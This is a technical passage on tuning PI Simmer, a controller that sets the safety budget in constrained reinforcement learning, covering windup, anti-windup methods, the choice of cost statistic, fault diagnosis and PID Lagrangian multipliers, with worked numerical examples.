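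Neither result limits the cost of any single episode. Errors in different epochs can cancel out. For example, a run with 100 epochs at a cost of 65 and 700 at about 8.6 has a mean cost of 15.6, the same as in the example above. An epoch's cost may itself be an average, which can hide bad episodes. Simsir and colleagues average over up to ten recent batches of completed episodes, and state that their bound does not make each policy or episode safe. If PI Simmer's controller were given the maximum cost instead of the mean, its input would reflect the worst episode in each epoch, but a safe epoch could still offset an unsafe one.

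### Delay, noise and a changing agent

The toy model's agent responds immediately, always in the same way and without randomness, whereas a trained network needs time to adapt to a new budget. If the cost follows the budget one epoch late, a proportional controller is stable only when $aK$ is below 1, instead of 2. A gain of 0.01 still leaves a wide margin. But with the pendulum gains, a slope of 1 and no limit on the sum, a delay of two epochs is enough to keep the slow oscillations from dying out.

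*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that a multiplier that reacts only after a violation can lag behind changes in the policy if the cost estimates arrive late.

Noise keeps the budget moving even after it has reached its resting point. For independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a proportional controller gives the budget a long-run variance of

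$$\frac{K\sigma^2}{a\,(2 - aK)} .$$

With a slope of 1 and $\sigma = 5$, the standard deviation of the budget is about 0.35 for a gain of 0.01 and 1.1 for a gain of 0.1. At the gain of 0.01, adding the unlimited integral term with $K_i = 0.005$ raises the standard deviation to about 2.5, because each random error starts a new slow oscillation.

The biggest omission is that $a$ and $b$ both change during learning, as the agent finds new routes or forgets old ones, so a gain that works early in training may be wrong later. If $b$ rises by 0.02 per epoch, a proportional controller with a gain of 0.01 and a slope of 1 settles with the cost 2 units above the reference, where it stays for as long as the drift lasts. If $b$ falls at the same rate because the agent is becoming safer, the cost stays 2 units below the reference.

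*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses a different model of Lagrangian training, in which the multiplier affects how quickly the trend of the cost changes, and a single unknown disturbance represents noise and policy drift. The method estimates this disturbance from measured costs during training and corrects for it. If a budget influenced the cost in the same indirect way, even a small proportional gain would make the loop unstable unless the agent's own learning damped the swings. A designer can test for this by changing the budget once, with the controller off, and recording the cost over the following epochs. An immediate jump to a new level would support the toy model, but if the cost responded slowly or overshot, the designer would need a model with delay.

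## Limiting the step and preventing windup

The toy model did not limit how far or how fast the controller could move the budget. In practice, the budget needs both the step limit and a range limit, which sets its lowest and highest values. While either limit is restricting the budget, the controller's sum of past errors can keep growing, and the controller then reacts late when the agent's behaviour changes.

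### The step limit and the range limit

The step limit $\delta d$ prevents a single extreme epoch from moving the budget too far and keeps the policy close to familiar values of the safety state $z$. It also slows changes to the budget. With a limit of 1, the budget takes at least 15 epochs to return from 25 to 10, or about 800,000 steps at the usual Safety Gym epoch length.

The limits for raising and lowering the budget don't have to be equal. OmniSafe stores them as separate numbers, −1 and 1 by default, so a programmer could allow cuts of 3 but increases of only 1. Allowing larger cuts makes sense because an agent that began training with a budget of 10 has started many episodes at $z = 10$. A cut back to 10 therefore returns it to familiar inputs, while an increase beyond its highest earlier budget gives it unfamiliar ones. However, a larger permitted cut lets one unlucky epoch lower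 the budget further.

The range limit has a cap and a floor. The cap stops the agent from training under a looser budget than the finished agent must meet. Without the cap, the scheduled reference in the toy model pushed the budget to 28.75, above the target of 25. The floor keeps the budget high enough for the agent to do the task.

Both limits cause saturation, but they affect the budget differently. When a request exceeds the step limit, the budget keeps moving at a constant speed, whatever the size of the error. When the budget is at its cap, even a tiny requested increase leaves it unchanged. Åström and Murray describe a saturated controller as running in open loop, meaning that the measurement no longer influences the control input. In PI Simmer, the measured cost no longer influences the budget until the request comes back within the limits.

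### How the sum winds up

Åström and Murray illustrate windup with a car's cruise control. The car meets a hill so steep that it slows down even after the controller opens the throttle fully. The speed error persists, so the integral term keeps growing, although the throttle cannot open any further. About 20 seconds later the car is back at the chosen speed, but the integral term is still large enough to keep the throttle fully open. The car therefore overshoots and takes another 15 seconds to settle.

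The same thing happens to a budget. Suppose the error is −10 for thirty epochs, because the agent's cost is ten units above the reference, and then +2 for the rest of training. If the controller sums all past errors, the sum reaches −300 and needs 150 epochs at +2 to return to zero. If it sums only the last ten errors, the sum never falls below −100. Once the error changes to +2, each new epoch replaces an error of −10 with one of +2, which raises the sum by 12, so the sum turns positive in the ninth epoch.

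The following example of the effect on the budget uses the pendulum gains $K_p = 0.01$ and $K_i = 0.005$, a step limit of 1, a budget range from 10 to 25, a starting budget of 25, no smoothing and no anti-windup term. With the unlimited sum, the budget falls to its minimum of 10 in epoch 23 and stays there until epoch 179, although the agent has been below its reference since epoch 31. With the ten-error sum, the budget rises again in epoch 39.

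Windup at the floor wastes training time, because the agent works under a needlessly strict budget. Windup at the cap is a safety problem.

### A burst of cost at the cap

Suppose the budget starts at 10, and the reference and the cap are both 25. For 100 epochs the agent's cost is 20, so every error is +5. The budget reaches the cap in epoch 33 and stays there, but the errors keep adding up, and by epoch 100 their sum is 500 if nothing limits it. Then the agent changes its route, and its cost jumps to 40. Every error is now −15, so the controller should cut the budget.

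With the same gains and limits as before, the request in epoch $m$ of the burst is

$$-0.15 + 0.005\,(500 - 15m) = 2.35 - 0.075\,m ,$$

which stays positive until $m = 32$. The budget therefore remains at 25 for 31 epochs, or about 1,600 episodes with 40 unsafe steps each. The next table compares this result with several remedies. To isolate the controller, the example keeps the cost at 40 whatever the budget does.

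| Treatment of past errors | First epoch of the burst with a budget cut | Budget after ten epochs of the burst |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all errors, no protection | 32 | 25.0 |
| PI Simmer's term, $K_{aw}$ = 0.01 or 0.04, sum of all errors | 32 | 25.0 |
| Sum halted while the budget is at its cap | 9 | 24.9 |
| Sum of the last ten errors | 2 | 20.5 |
| No sum, proportional term only | 1 | 23.5 |
| Back-calculation, gain 0.5 | 1 | 19.1 |

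If the controller cuts the budget late, the learning algorithm still penalises costs above 25 during the burst and may bring the cost down before the controller reacts. Until the cut, however, the agent lacks the extra pressure of a stricter budget, which the controller is meant to provide.

### Removing or shortening the sum

The simplest remedy is to drop the integral term. The budget is already a running total of past changes, and clipping it to its range discards anything beyond the cap, so the first negative error lowers the budget immediately. Control engineers use the same property when they write a PI controller in incremental form, which computes a change to the previous output at each step. Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues chose that form for their reference implementation partly because it has built-in protection against windup. PI Simmer also outputs a change, but it computes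 that change from a separate sum of errors, so it loses this protection.

The printed versions of PI Simmer don't limit the budget's range, so the budget itself winds up. In the earlier example of a robot with 5 unsafe steps and a reference of 25, the budget rose by 160 over 800 epochs. If the robot's cost then jumps to 40, the same gain of 0.01 lowers the budget by only 0.15 per epoch, so undoing the rise takes more than 1,000 epochs. Adding a range limit takes one line of code.

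If the designer wants an integral term, a short window limits windup. Once the error changes sign and keeps its new sign, a sum of the last ten errors takes that sign within ten epochs, whatever happened before. In the burst, the sum changes sign in only three epochs because the new errors are larger than the old ones, and the proportional term moves the first cut up to the second epoch. The window needs no saturation test or extra gain. But its length affects stability, as the 50-error sum in the toy model showed, and a ten-error sum cannot build up a correction over a long period.

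### Halting the sum

Another remedy, called conditional integration, is to stop adding errors while the controller is saturated. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that adds the new error only if the previous request was within the limits.

This rule can make PI Simmer keep raising the budget when it should lower it. Suppose the sum is 190 and the agent has an epoch with a cost of 5 against a reference of 25. The error of +20 raises the sum to 210 and the request to 1.25, which exceeds the step limit of 1, so the sum halts. The cost then rises to 29 and stays there. Each error is now −4, and the request is $-0.04 + 0.005 \times 210 = 1.01$. This is still above the step limit, so the sum remains halted and the negative errors never enter it. The controller raises the budget by 1 per epoch until it reaches the cap and holds it there, although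 the agent exceeds its cost limit in every epoch.

A test of direction avoids the trap: halt the sum only if the new error would push the request further past the limit. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, use such a test for a Lagrange multiplier. Their error is the mean cost per step minus the limit, so it is positive when the agent is too costly, the reverse of PI Simmer's. After each batch of data, their controller computes a provisional sum and a provisional multiplier:

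$$\tilde I_k = I_{k-1} + e_k, \qquad \tilde u_k = \lambda_k + K_P e_k + K_I \tilde I_k + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1}) .$$

The controller then clips $\tilde u_k$ to the range from 0 to 50 to get the next multiplier. If $\tilde u_k$ is above 50 and the error is positive, or if $\tilde u_k$ is below 0 and the error is negative, the controller keeps the old sum $I_{k-1}$. Otherwise it accepts $\tilde I_k$. Like PI Simmer, this controller updates the quantity it controls by adding a correction based on a sum of errors, so the rule carries over easily.

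Hou and colleagues prove by induction that the stored sum cannot grow during an unbroken run of such saturated updates, because the rule rejects the new error each time and leaves the sum unchanged. They state that this result does not establish convergence of the multiplier, the policy or the constrained problem as a whole.

The proposition also does not cover errors that entered the sum before saturation. In the burst example, the sum is already 160 when the budget reaches its cap. Freezing the sum there shortens the delay from 32 epochs to 9, but the sum still has to come down from 160. Hou and colleagues also clip the stored sum when the error reverses during saturation, which could shorten the delay further.

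Experiments by Hou and colleagues give modest support for the anti-windup rule. They trained agents for 500,000 steps on two navigation tasks and a hopping robot, with five random seeds each. They then tested each policy on 20 episodes and measured the mean cost rate in the worst 5 percent, which is the single worst episode. Switching off the rule raised the average of this measure on all three tasks, most on the Button task, where it rose from 0.414 to 0.668. Results from individual seeds overlapped, so Hou and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

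The direction of the result fits the burst example. A multiplier at zero is like a budget at its cap, because in both cases the controller cannot relax the constraint any further. If safe batches keep adding negative errors to the multiplier's sum, the multiplier will be late to rise when the cost rises.

### Draining the sum

Back-calculation reduces the stored sum while the controller is saturated. Let $I_k$ be the integral term, with the gain $K_i$ already included, and let $u_k$ be the change that the controller actually makes to the budget. The update is

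$$I_k = I_{k-1} + K_i e_k + K_t\,(u_{k-1} - u_{k-1}^{\text{raw}}), \qquad u_k^{\text{raw}} = K_p e_k + I_k .$$

Without saturation, the difference in brackets is zero and the integral term works as usual. When the request is too large, the difference is negative and lowers the integral term, and this reduction carries over to later updates. A larger tracking gain $K_t$ lowers the integral term faster.

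With the budget at its cap, $u_k$ is zero. If the error stays at $e$, the integral term stops changing when the drain matches the inflow:

$$K_t\,u^{\text{raw}} = K_i e \quad\Rightarrow\quad u^{\text{raw}} = \frac{K_i e}{K_t} .$$

In the burst example, with $K_t = 0.5$, the request settles at $0.025/0.5 = 0.05$ during the safe period. The proportional term supplies all of this, so the integral term is zero and there is no backlog. The first error of −15 immediately produces a cut of 0.25.

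The requested step stays above the cap while the error is positive. Back-calculation keeps it close to the cap, so it can drop below the cap soon after the error changes sign.

A common textbook rule sets the tracking time, the number of epochs over which the backlog drains, equal to the integral time $K_p/K_i$. With the pendulum gains, this is two epochs, so $K_t = 1/2$. Caparroz and colleagues tested the rule in simulations of simple industrial processes with delay. When a temporary disturbance caused the saturation, the best tracking time was generally shorter than the rule gives. When the setpoint was out of reach, the rule usually did best, although conditional integration was better for some slow processes with cautious controllers. They conclude that no single method is best in every case.

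Their ranking does not transfer directly to budgets. They scored each method by its total absolute error, which weights errors above and below the setpoint equally, whereas cutting the budget late is more dangerous than raising it late. Their processes also do not accumulate the controller's output, whereas PI Simmer's budget does. An exercise in *Feedback Systems* covers a closer case, a PI controller with a saturating output and a process that integrates that output. The exercise is to prove that the loop is stable if the tracking gain exceeds $K_i/K_p$, which is also 0.5 per epoch for the pendulum gains. It assumes continuous time and no delay, so the threshold is a guide to the size of $K_t$ but does not guarantee stability here.

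Too large a gain makes the controller sensitive to noise. With $K_t = 1$ in the burst example, suppose one epoch during the safe period happens to have a cost of 5 instead of 20. The request jumps to 0.25, the cap blocks it, and back-calculation subtracts all of it from the integral term. In the next epoch the cost is 20 again, comfortably below the reference, but the controller cuts the budget by 0.125 because the previous epoch was unusually safe. With $K_t = 0.5$, the same sequence causes no cut.

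Caparroz and colleagues also propose a hybrid for controllers in incremental form. It first cancels the part of the latest integral step that pushes the output past the limit, then removes part of any excess that remains. The printed pseudocode defines the saturation error as the applied output minus the requested one, but this sign must be reversed for the corrections that follow to work.

### PI Simmer's own term

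PI Simmer's anti-windup term uses the same difference between the applied and requested change, but it adds the difference to the next request instead of the stored sum. Suppose the proportional and integral terms add up to a constant $v$ above the step limit. Each applied change is then $\delta d$, and as long as the request stays above the limit,

$$u_k^{\text{raw}} = v + K_{aw}\,\big(\delta d - u_{k-1}^{\text{raw}}\big) .$$

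Setting the request equal to its previous value gives the level at which it settles:

$$u^{\text{raw}} = \frac{v + K_{aw}\,\delta d}{1 + K_{aw}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u^{\text{raw}} - \delta d = \frac{v - \delta d}{1 + K_{aw}} .$$

Each epoch multiplies the request's distance from this level by $-K_{aw}$, so the request converges when the gain is between 0 and 1. The anti-windup term divides the excess over the limit by $1 + K_{aw}$, but the excess remains positive whenever $v$ is above $\delta d$, so the term alone cannot end steady saturation. With $v = 1.5$ and $\delta d = 1$, a gain of 0.01 brings the request down to 1.495 and a gain of 0.04 to 1.481. The applied change is 1 in both cases, as it would be without the term.

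The term can affect the budget only around when $v$ falls back to the limit. If the last excess was 0.5 and the gain is 0.04, the term reduces the next change by 0.02. Meanwhile, the sum keeps growing as long as the error points outward. This is why PI Simmer's term does no better than the unprotected controller in the burst example.

Limiting the budget's range can disable the anti-windup term, because the printed algorithm defines the "applied" change as the request after the step limit only. If a programmer adds a cap on the budget without changing this definition, a blocked increase of 0.5 still counts as an applied increase of 0.5, and the anti-windup term is zero. OmniSafe avoids this by feeding back the change actually made after both limits. At the cap, the applied change is zero, so a constant $v$ gives a request of $v/(1 + K_{aw})$, which is still positive. The feedback also leaves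 the stored errors unchanged. OmniSafe's main protection against a late response is its ten-error window.

The gain, which OmniSafe calls `kd`, should stay below 1. With a gain of 2 and a constant $v$ of 0.3, the controller first computes an increase of 0.3, which the cap blocks. It next computes a change of $0.3 - 2 \times 0.3 = -0.3$, so it cuts the budget even though the agent is within its limit. It then restores the budget, and the cycle repeats.

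### The published test of the anti-windup gain

Sootla and colleagues tested the anti-windup gain $K_{aw}$ at 0, 0.01 and 0.04, with $K_p = 0.1$, $K_i = 0.04$ and no smoothing. Here $K_p$ is ten times and $K_i$ eight times its value in the main pendulum run, so saturation is much more likely. They report that with $K_{aw} = 0$ the controller was always saturated and did not react to violations, which became more frequent. Larger gains reduced the risk of saturation but weakened the integral term.

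The printed formula cannot easily produce such differences, as a calculation with the same gains shows. Suppose the step limit is 1, the controller sums all errors, and the error is +5 for 100 epochs and −5 afterwards. The table gives the first epoch after the error changes sign in which the requested step is back within the limit.

| $K_{aw}$ | Printed formula | Back-calculation with $K_t = K_{aw}$ |
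|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 46 |
| 0.04 | 93 | 15 |

Under back-calculation, the three gains lead to clearly different behaviour, in the order that Sootla and colleagues report. Larger gains also reduce the integral term more, which would explain why they found that term less effective. Their experiments therefore most likely fed the difference into the integral term, although the printed formula does not reset that term. The main text of their paper supports this reading, because it describes $K_{aw}$ as a parameter that resets the integral term, more aggressively at higher values.

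Back-calculation does not explain everything. A controller that is always saturated in one direction would change the budget by $\delta d$ every epoch. Sootla and colleagues plot about 800 epochs on a scale from 20 to 35, so any step limit above about 0.02 would carry the budget off that scale. Their code may therefore have enforced the range limit that the printed algorithm omits, or it may have added each correction to the scheduled budget, as their test of the smoothing weight also suggested. In the second case, a saturated correction would hold the budget at a fixed distance from the schedule, which fits their remark that the controller stopped reacting.

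The paper also doesn't give the step limit or the length of the error sum for these runs. With a short window, the backlog would be small even at a gain of zero, and the results for the three settings should differ much less. The test is therefore good evidence that windup occurred in the paper's controller and that some form of feedback from saturation reduced it, but weak evidence for the term as printed. A programmer who wants the reported effect should feed the difference into the integral term, using the change left after both limits. If the sum is windowed, the drained amount needs a separate running total, because the window alone would not retain it.

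## Setting the gains and recognising faults

PI Simmer's settings depend on one another. For example, switching from the mean cost to the maximum can make every error several times larger, which would make the previous gains too high. It is therefore best to choose what the controller measures first, then the schedule and limits, and then the gains. Two trial runs with the controller off, one at the lowest planned budget and one at the target, provide most of the numbers needed.

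### Units and the cost statistic

The reference, the measured cost, the range limit and the step limit must all be in the same unit. In OmniSafe, this means converting the step limit by hand.

The choice of statistic has a larger effect than it seems. Suppose episode costs follow a bell curve with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5, and the reference is 25. The table gives the expected values of three statistics for this same policy at increasing numbers of episodes per epoch.

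| Statistic | 10 episodes | 50 episodes | 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 22.7 | 23.5 | 23.7 |
| Maximum | 22.7 | 26.2 | 30.2 |

If the error is based on the epoch's maximum, it is +2.3 for an epoch of 10 episodes and −5.2 for one of 500. The controller would loosen the budget in the first case and tighten it in the second, although the policy is the same. Changing the batch size therefore means reconsidering the reference. The maximum is also noisier than the mean. With 50 episodes per epoch, its standard deviation across epochs is about 2.3, compared with 0.7 for the mean.

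The mean has the opposite weakness, because it can hide rare bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean is 10, so a controller with a reference of 25 would have an error of +15 and loosen the budget. In their experiments on PointPush1, a box-pushing task with a budget of 25, one method had a mean cost of 20, but the worst tenth of its test episodes averaged 204.

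Rare costs also make the measured mean unreliable. If an epoch has only ten episodes, the policy in the example has a measured mean of 0 about 35 percent of the time and of 30 or more about 7 percent of the time. For the easier case where almost every episode has some cost, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the relative variance of the estimated constraint value to a multiple of $1/N$ for $N$ episodes, so four times as many episodes halve the noise. When costs are rare, most episodes add little information about the size of the costs, so an epoch needs more episodes.

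The average of the worst tenth of episodes is a reasonable compromise between the mean and the maximum. It depends much less on the number of episodes than the maximum does, and it is 100 for the policy that looks safe if judged by the mean. But it needs a fairly large number of episodes per epoch, since with only ten it equals the maximum, and it still allows single episodes to exceed the limit.

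A stricter statistic also needs a reference that the agent can meet. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint, including one that tracks the remaining budget and penalises overspending, as Sauté RL does. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130. With that statistic and a reference of 25, PI Simmer's error would be below −100 in every epoch, and the controller would drive the budget to its floor. On such a task, controlling the mean and recording the worst tenth separately makes more sense.

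### Schedule and range

The cap should be the target budget, and the floor should be the lowest budget at which the agent still learns the task. A higher floor provides less protection early in training.

The Sauté PPO results in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* illustrate what a pair of trial runs can show. Each cell lists the return, then the mean cost.

| Task | Budget of 5 | Budget of 25 |
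|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,704 / 3.9 | 2,711 / 17.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,743 / 3.7 | 2,793 / 17.1 |

On these two running tasks, the strict budget of 5 lowered the return by less than 2 percent, so it would be a workable floor. The same paper's navigation tasks need a higher budget, because the agent never met that one. If the trial run with the lowest budget fails, a coarse search saves time by covering a wide range in few runs. *OmniPiano*, for example, used four limits, each about three times the one below.

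The trial runs also give a rough slope for the toy model. On Ant, the cost rose by 13.6 when the budget rose by 20, a slope of 0.68. The slope on HalfCheetah was 0.67. Both slopes come from fully trained agents, so they are probably upper estimates.

A schedule that rises too slowly wastes training time, but one that rises too quickly can make the agent look safer than it is. Suppose the cost stays at 18 while the reference rises from 10 to 15 and then to 20. The error goes from −8 to −3 to +2, and the controller begins to loosen the budget even though the agent has learned nothing. The cost should therefore settle at or below the reference before the next rise.

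There is little direct evidence on the best speed. The closest test is in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, which varied how fast the reference fell from the agent's initial cost to the limit. With PPO on RacecarGoal, a driving task, the agent violated the limit 33 to 34 percent of the time at the two slowest speeds and 49 to 63 percent at the three fastest. On CarPush, the rates from slowest to fastest were 45, 16, 57, 12 and 34 percent, which form no pattern. These results suggest that the best speed depends on the task, but they can't give a speed for PI Simmer because the reference in these runs controlled a multiplier and became stricter over time.

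### Step limit and smoothing

The step limit $\delta d$ depends on how quickly the budget should be able to fall. If it should be able to fall through its full range of 15 units in 30 epochs, the limit is 0.5 units per epoch. A larger limit exposes the policy to unfamiliar values of the safety state, and a smaller one leaves the budget too high for too long after a real rise in cost.

Smoothing reduces noise but adds delay. If the noise is independent across epochs, the standard deviation of the smoothed error is $\sqrt{\tau/(2-\tau)}$ times that of the raw error. The average age of the errors in the smoothed value is $(1-\tau)/\tau$ epochs.

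| $\tau$ | Noise that remains | Average age of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 epochs |
| 0.5 | 58% | 1 epoch |
| 0.2 | 33% | 4 epochs |
| 0.1 | 23% | 9 epochs |
| 0.005 | 5% | 199 epochs |

Smoothing spreads an outlier over later epochs rather than removing it, which can make the step limit ineffective. Suppose the controller has only a proportional term with $K_p = 0.1$, the step limit is 1, and a single epoch has an error of −75 among epochs with no error. Without smoothing, the controller computes a cut of 7.5, the limit reduces it to 1, and no further cuts follow. With $\tau = 0.1$, the first cut is only 0.75 and each later one is a tenth smaller than the one before, so none reaches the limit and the cuts eventually add up to 7.5.

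Clipping the raw error before smoothing it protects better against outliers. With errors clipped to ±20, the same outlier lowers the budget by 2 in total. However, the controller then responds no more strongly to a very severe violation than to one of 20 units.

### The published tests

Sootla and colleagues varied the smoothing weight and the two main gains on the pendulum task. For the main pendulum run, they used $K_p = 0.01$, $K_i = 0.005$, $K_{aw} = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.995$.

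| Setting varied | Values | Other settings | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | 0.001, 0.005, 0.99, 0.995, 1 | $K_p$ = 0.1, $K_i$ = 0.005, $K_{aw}$ = 0.01 | Low values keep the budget near the schedule, but violations continue; high values react, with sharp early changes |
| $K_p$ | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | $K_i$ = 0.005, $K_{aw}$ = 0.1, $\tau$ = 0.995 | A small gain is enough |
| $K_i$ | 0.005, 0.01, 0.04 | $K_p$ = 0.1, $K_{aw}$ = 0.01, $\tau$ = 1 | High values change the budget aggressively and later saturate |

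These tests show the direction of each setting's effect more reliably than its size. They cover one simple task, and the results are curves over about 800 epochs, with no table of values. None of the runs uses exactly the same settings as the main run. The plots for $\tau$ and $K_i$ are also harder to interpret because they are titled "Safety cost" while the discussion is about the budget.

Sootla and colleagues explain that a low $\tau$ filters out violations as if they were passing fluctuations. After $n$ epochs of a constant error, the smoothed error reaches a fraction $1-(1-\tau)^n$ of that error. With $\tau = 0.005$, that is 39 percent after 100 epochs, and with $\tau = 0.001$ it is only 55 percent after all 800. A high $\tau$ lets the controller react to the constant violations early in training, which is why the budget changes so sharply then.

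Their advice to start with a high $\tau$ is sensible, but they tested no values between 0.005 and 0.99. Values from 0.2 to 0.5 would remove much of the noise with a delay of only a few epochs, and may well be better when the statistic is a noisy maximum.

### The proportional gain

$K_p$ is easiest to set with the integral gain at zero. Sootla and colleagues instead chose $K_i$ before $K_p$ when tuning the multiplier's controller on Safety Gym. That order suits a multiplier because it needs the integral term to hold its value, whereas PI Simmer's budget holds its value without an integral term.

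In the toy model, a proportional controller halves the budget's distance from its resting point in about $0.69/(aK_p)$ epochs. With the slope measured on Ant, $a = 0.68$, this takes about 100 epochs at a gain of 0.01 and 20 epochs at 0.05. The lower gain is just fast enough if the schedule keeps each reference for 200 epochs. If the reference changes every 50 epochs, the budget will lag far behind at that gain.

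Too high a gain makes the budget follow noise in the measured cost. The size of this effect can be estimated from the trial run at the target by multiplying $K_p$ by the standard deviation of the measured cost across epochs after training has settled. With a standard deviation of 5, noise moves the budget by about 0.5 in a typical epoch at a gain of 0.1, and by about 0.05 at a gain of 0.01.

Sootla and colleagues advise a small $K_p$ because the budget should stay fairly close to the schedule and does not need drastic changes. That is a good argument, but their test of $K_p$ adds little to it. The highest value in that test was 0.01, so it cannot show that 0.1 is too high, and they used $K_p = 0.1$ when they varied $\tau$ and $K_i$.

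### The integral gain, its window and the anti-windup gain

A designer should add the integral term only if the cost keeps lagging behind a rising reference and the lag matters. The designer should first choose the length of the error sum, because it determines how strongly a given $K_i$ acts. With the working values, a sum of ten errors turns a constant error $e$ into an integral term of $0.05e$, as in the toy model. This is five times the proportional term, although $K_i$ is only half of $K_p$. The two terms are equal after $K_p/K_i = 2$ epochs, and from then on the controller responds mainly to past errors. With $K_p = 0.1$ and the same $K_i$, the proportional term would be twice the integral term. The published test of $K_p$ may therefore have changed the controller's response very little, since with a ten-error sum, gains of 0, 0.005 and 0.01 give total responses of $0.05e$, $0.055e$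 and $0.06e$.

A long window also prolongs the effect of an outlier. With the working gains, a step limit of 1 and no smoothing, a single error of −75 produces a requested change of −1.125, which the limit reduces to −1. The error then stays in the sum for nine more epochs and lowers the budget by another 0.375 in each, for a total reduction of about 4.4 units.

If $K_i$ is too low, the integral term does nothing useful. If it is too high, the request soon exceeds the step limit. For example, suppose $K_p = 0.1$, the step limit is 1, the integral term sums all errors so far, and the error stays at 5. The request reaches the limit after 20 epochs with $K_i = 0.005$, after 10 with 0.01 and after 3 with 0.04. This fits the saturation that Sootla and colleagues saw at the highest gain, where the controller lost much of its ability to react to violations.

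The anti-windup gain is the last to set. If it is too low, old errors remain in the integral term, and if it is too high, it cancels useful integral action. Sootla and colleagues advise raising it together with $K_i$, but they kept it low in the main run because saturation was rare. It can be zero if there is no integral term.

### Telling faults apart

Several faults look alike in a plot of the budget alone, so the training log should also include the raw cost, the smoothed error, and the requested and applied changes. OmniSafe's controller stores only the smoothed errors, which hides outliers and makes a reversed smoothing weight hard to spot.

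If the budget is stuck at its floor and the raw error is negative in every epoch, either the agent cannot meet the reference or the units don't match. If the raw error has turned positive but the requested change is still negative, the cause is windup or too much smoothing.

When the agent learns by a Lagrangian method, the multiplier's loop can also cause oscillation, as it did for Stooke and colleagues. Holding the budget constant for a few cycles shows which loop is responsible. If the cost keeps swinging, the multiplier's loop needs retuning, and changing PI Simmer's gains won't help.

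| Fault | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | The budget rises after a costly epoch and falls after a safe one | Compute the error as reference minus cost, not reference minus remaining budget |
| Reversed smoothing weight | The budget hardly moves during the early burst, then drifts the wrong way long after the cost has changed | In OmniSafe, set `polyak` to $1-\tau$ |
| Mismatched units | The error is large for an agent that is exactly on budget, or the budget crosses its whole range in a few epochs | Rescale the reference, cost, range and step limit by the same factor |
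| Budget stuck at the cap | The cost is above the reference, but the requested change is still positive | Shorten the error sum, or drain it during saturation as in back-calculation; Hou and colleagues' rule of halting the sum also helps |
| Budget stuck at the floor | The error stays negative however low the budget goes | Raise the floor and the reference to levels the agent met in a trial run |
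| Slow oscillation | The budget swings past its resting point over dozens of epochs, and lower gains make it worse | Remove the integral term or shorten its sum; with a long sum, lower $K_i$ much more than $K_p$ |
| Reaction to single outliers | One bad epoch lowers the budget for many epochs afterwards | Clip the raw error, collect more episodes per epoch, or replace the maximum with the average of the worst tenth |
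| Schedule faster than learning | The error improves only when the reference rises, while the cost stays the same or grows | Keep each reference for longer, and raise it only once the cost has settled below it |

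## Controlling the cost penalty instead of the budget, or both

PI Simmer adjusts the budget and lets the learning algorithm set the weight on safety cost. The main alternative keeps the budget fixed and uses the controller to adjust that weight, the Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. If the multiplier reacts too slowly, the agent breaks the limit, and if it reacts too strongly, the agent becomes too cautious.

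### Why the ordinary multiplier overshoots

The ordinary update adds up past excess costs, so the multiplier rises while the cost is above the budget and peaks when the cost returns to it. The high penalty then pushes the cost well below the budget, and the multiplier falls until the cost climbs back to the budget. Each peak in the multiplier comes a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, after a peak in the cost.

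Stooke and colleagues analyse this with a simpler problem: minimise $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) = 0$. In reinforcement learning, $x$ would be the policy's weights, $f$ the negative of the return, and $g$ the cost minus the budget. If gradient descent changes $x$ continuously while the multiplier accumulates $g$ at rate $\alpha$, then

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g .$$

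This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring force, which pulls $x$ back to the constraint, and $A$ determines the friction. Raising $\alpha$ stiffens the spring without adding friction.

A proportional term makes the multiplier respond to changes in $g$ as well, so that $\dot\lambda = \alpha g + \beta \dot g$. The equation becomes

$$\ddot{x} + \big(A + \beta\, \nabla g\, \nabla g^{\top}\big)\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g = 0 .$$

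The extra matrix can only add friction, because it contributes $\beta(\nabla g^{\top} v)^2$ for any direction of movement $v$, and this term is never negative. It slows movements that change the cost and does not affect other movements.

If $f(x) = -x$ and $g(x) = x$, reward pushes $x$ up and the constraint holds it at zero. Both functions are linear, so $A$ is zero. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and no proportional term, $x$ oscillates forever with a period of about 63 time units. The oscillation disappears once $\beta$ reaches $2\sqrt{\alpha} = 0.2$.

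### The PID Lagrangian algorithm

After each batch of episodes, the controller of Stooke and colleagues computes

$$\Delta = J_c - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\, I + \Delta), \qquad \partial = \max(0,\, J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}}),$$

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D\, \partial\big).$$

The error $\Delta$ is positive when the agent's cost is above the limit, the opposite of PI Simmer's sign convention. The derivative term $\partial$ responds to a rising cost even below the limit, but it never lowers the penalty when the cost falls. Keeping $I$ at or above zero prevents a long safe period from building up a negative sum that would delay the next increase in the penalty.

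In the following example, the limit is 25, the cost before the first epoch shown is 20, and $I$ starts at zero. The gains are $K_P = 0.05$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0.05$.

| Cost | Multiplier, integral term only | Multiplier, all three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 1.45 |
| 32 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 24 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 22 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

With the integral term alone, the multiplier peaks one epoch after the cost does and hardly falls once the agent is safe. With all three terms, it peaks at the same time as the cost.

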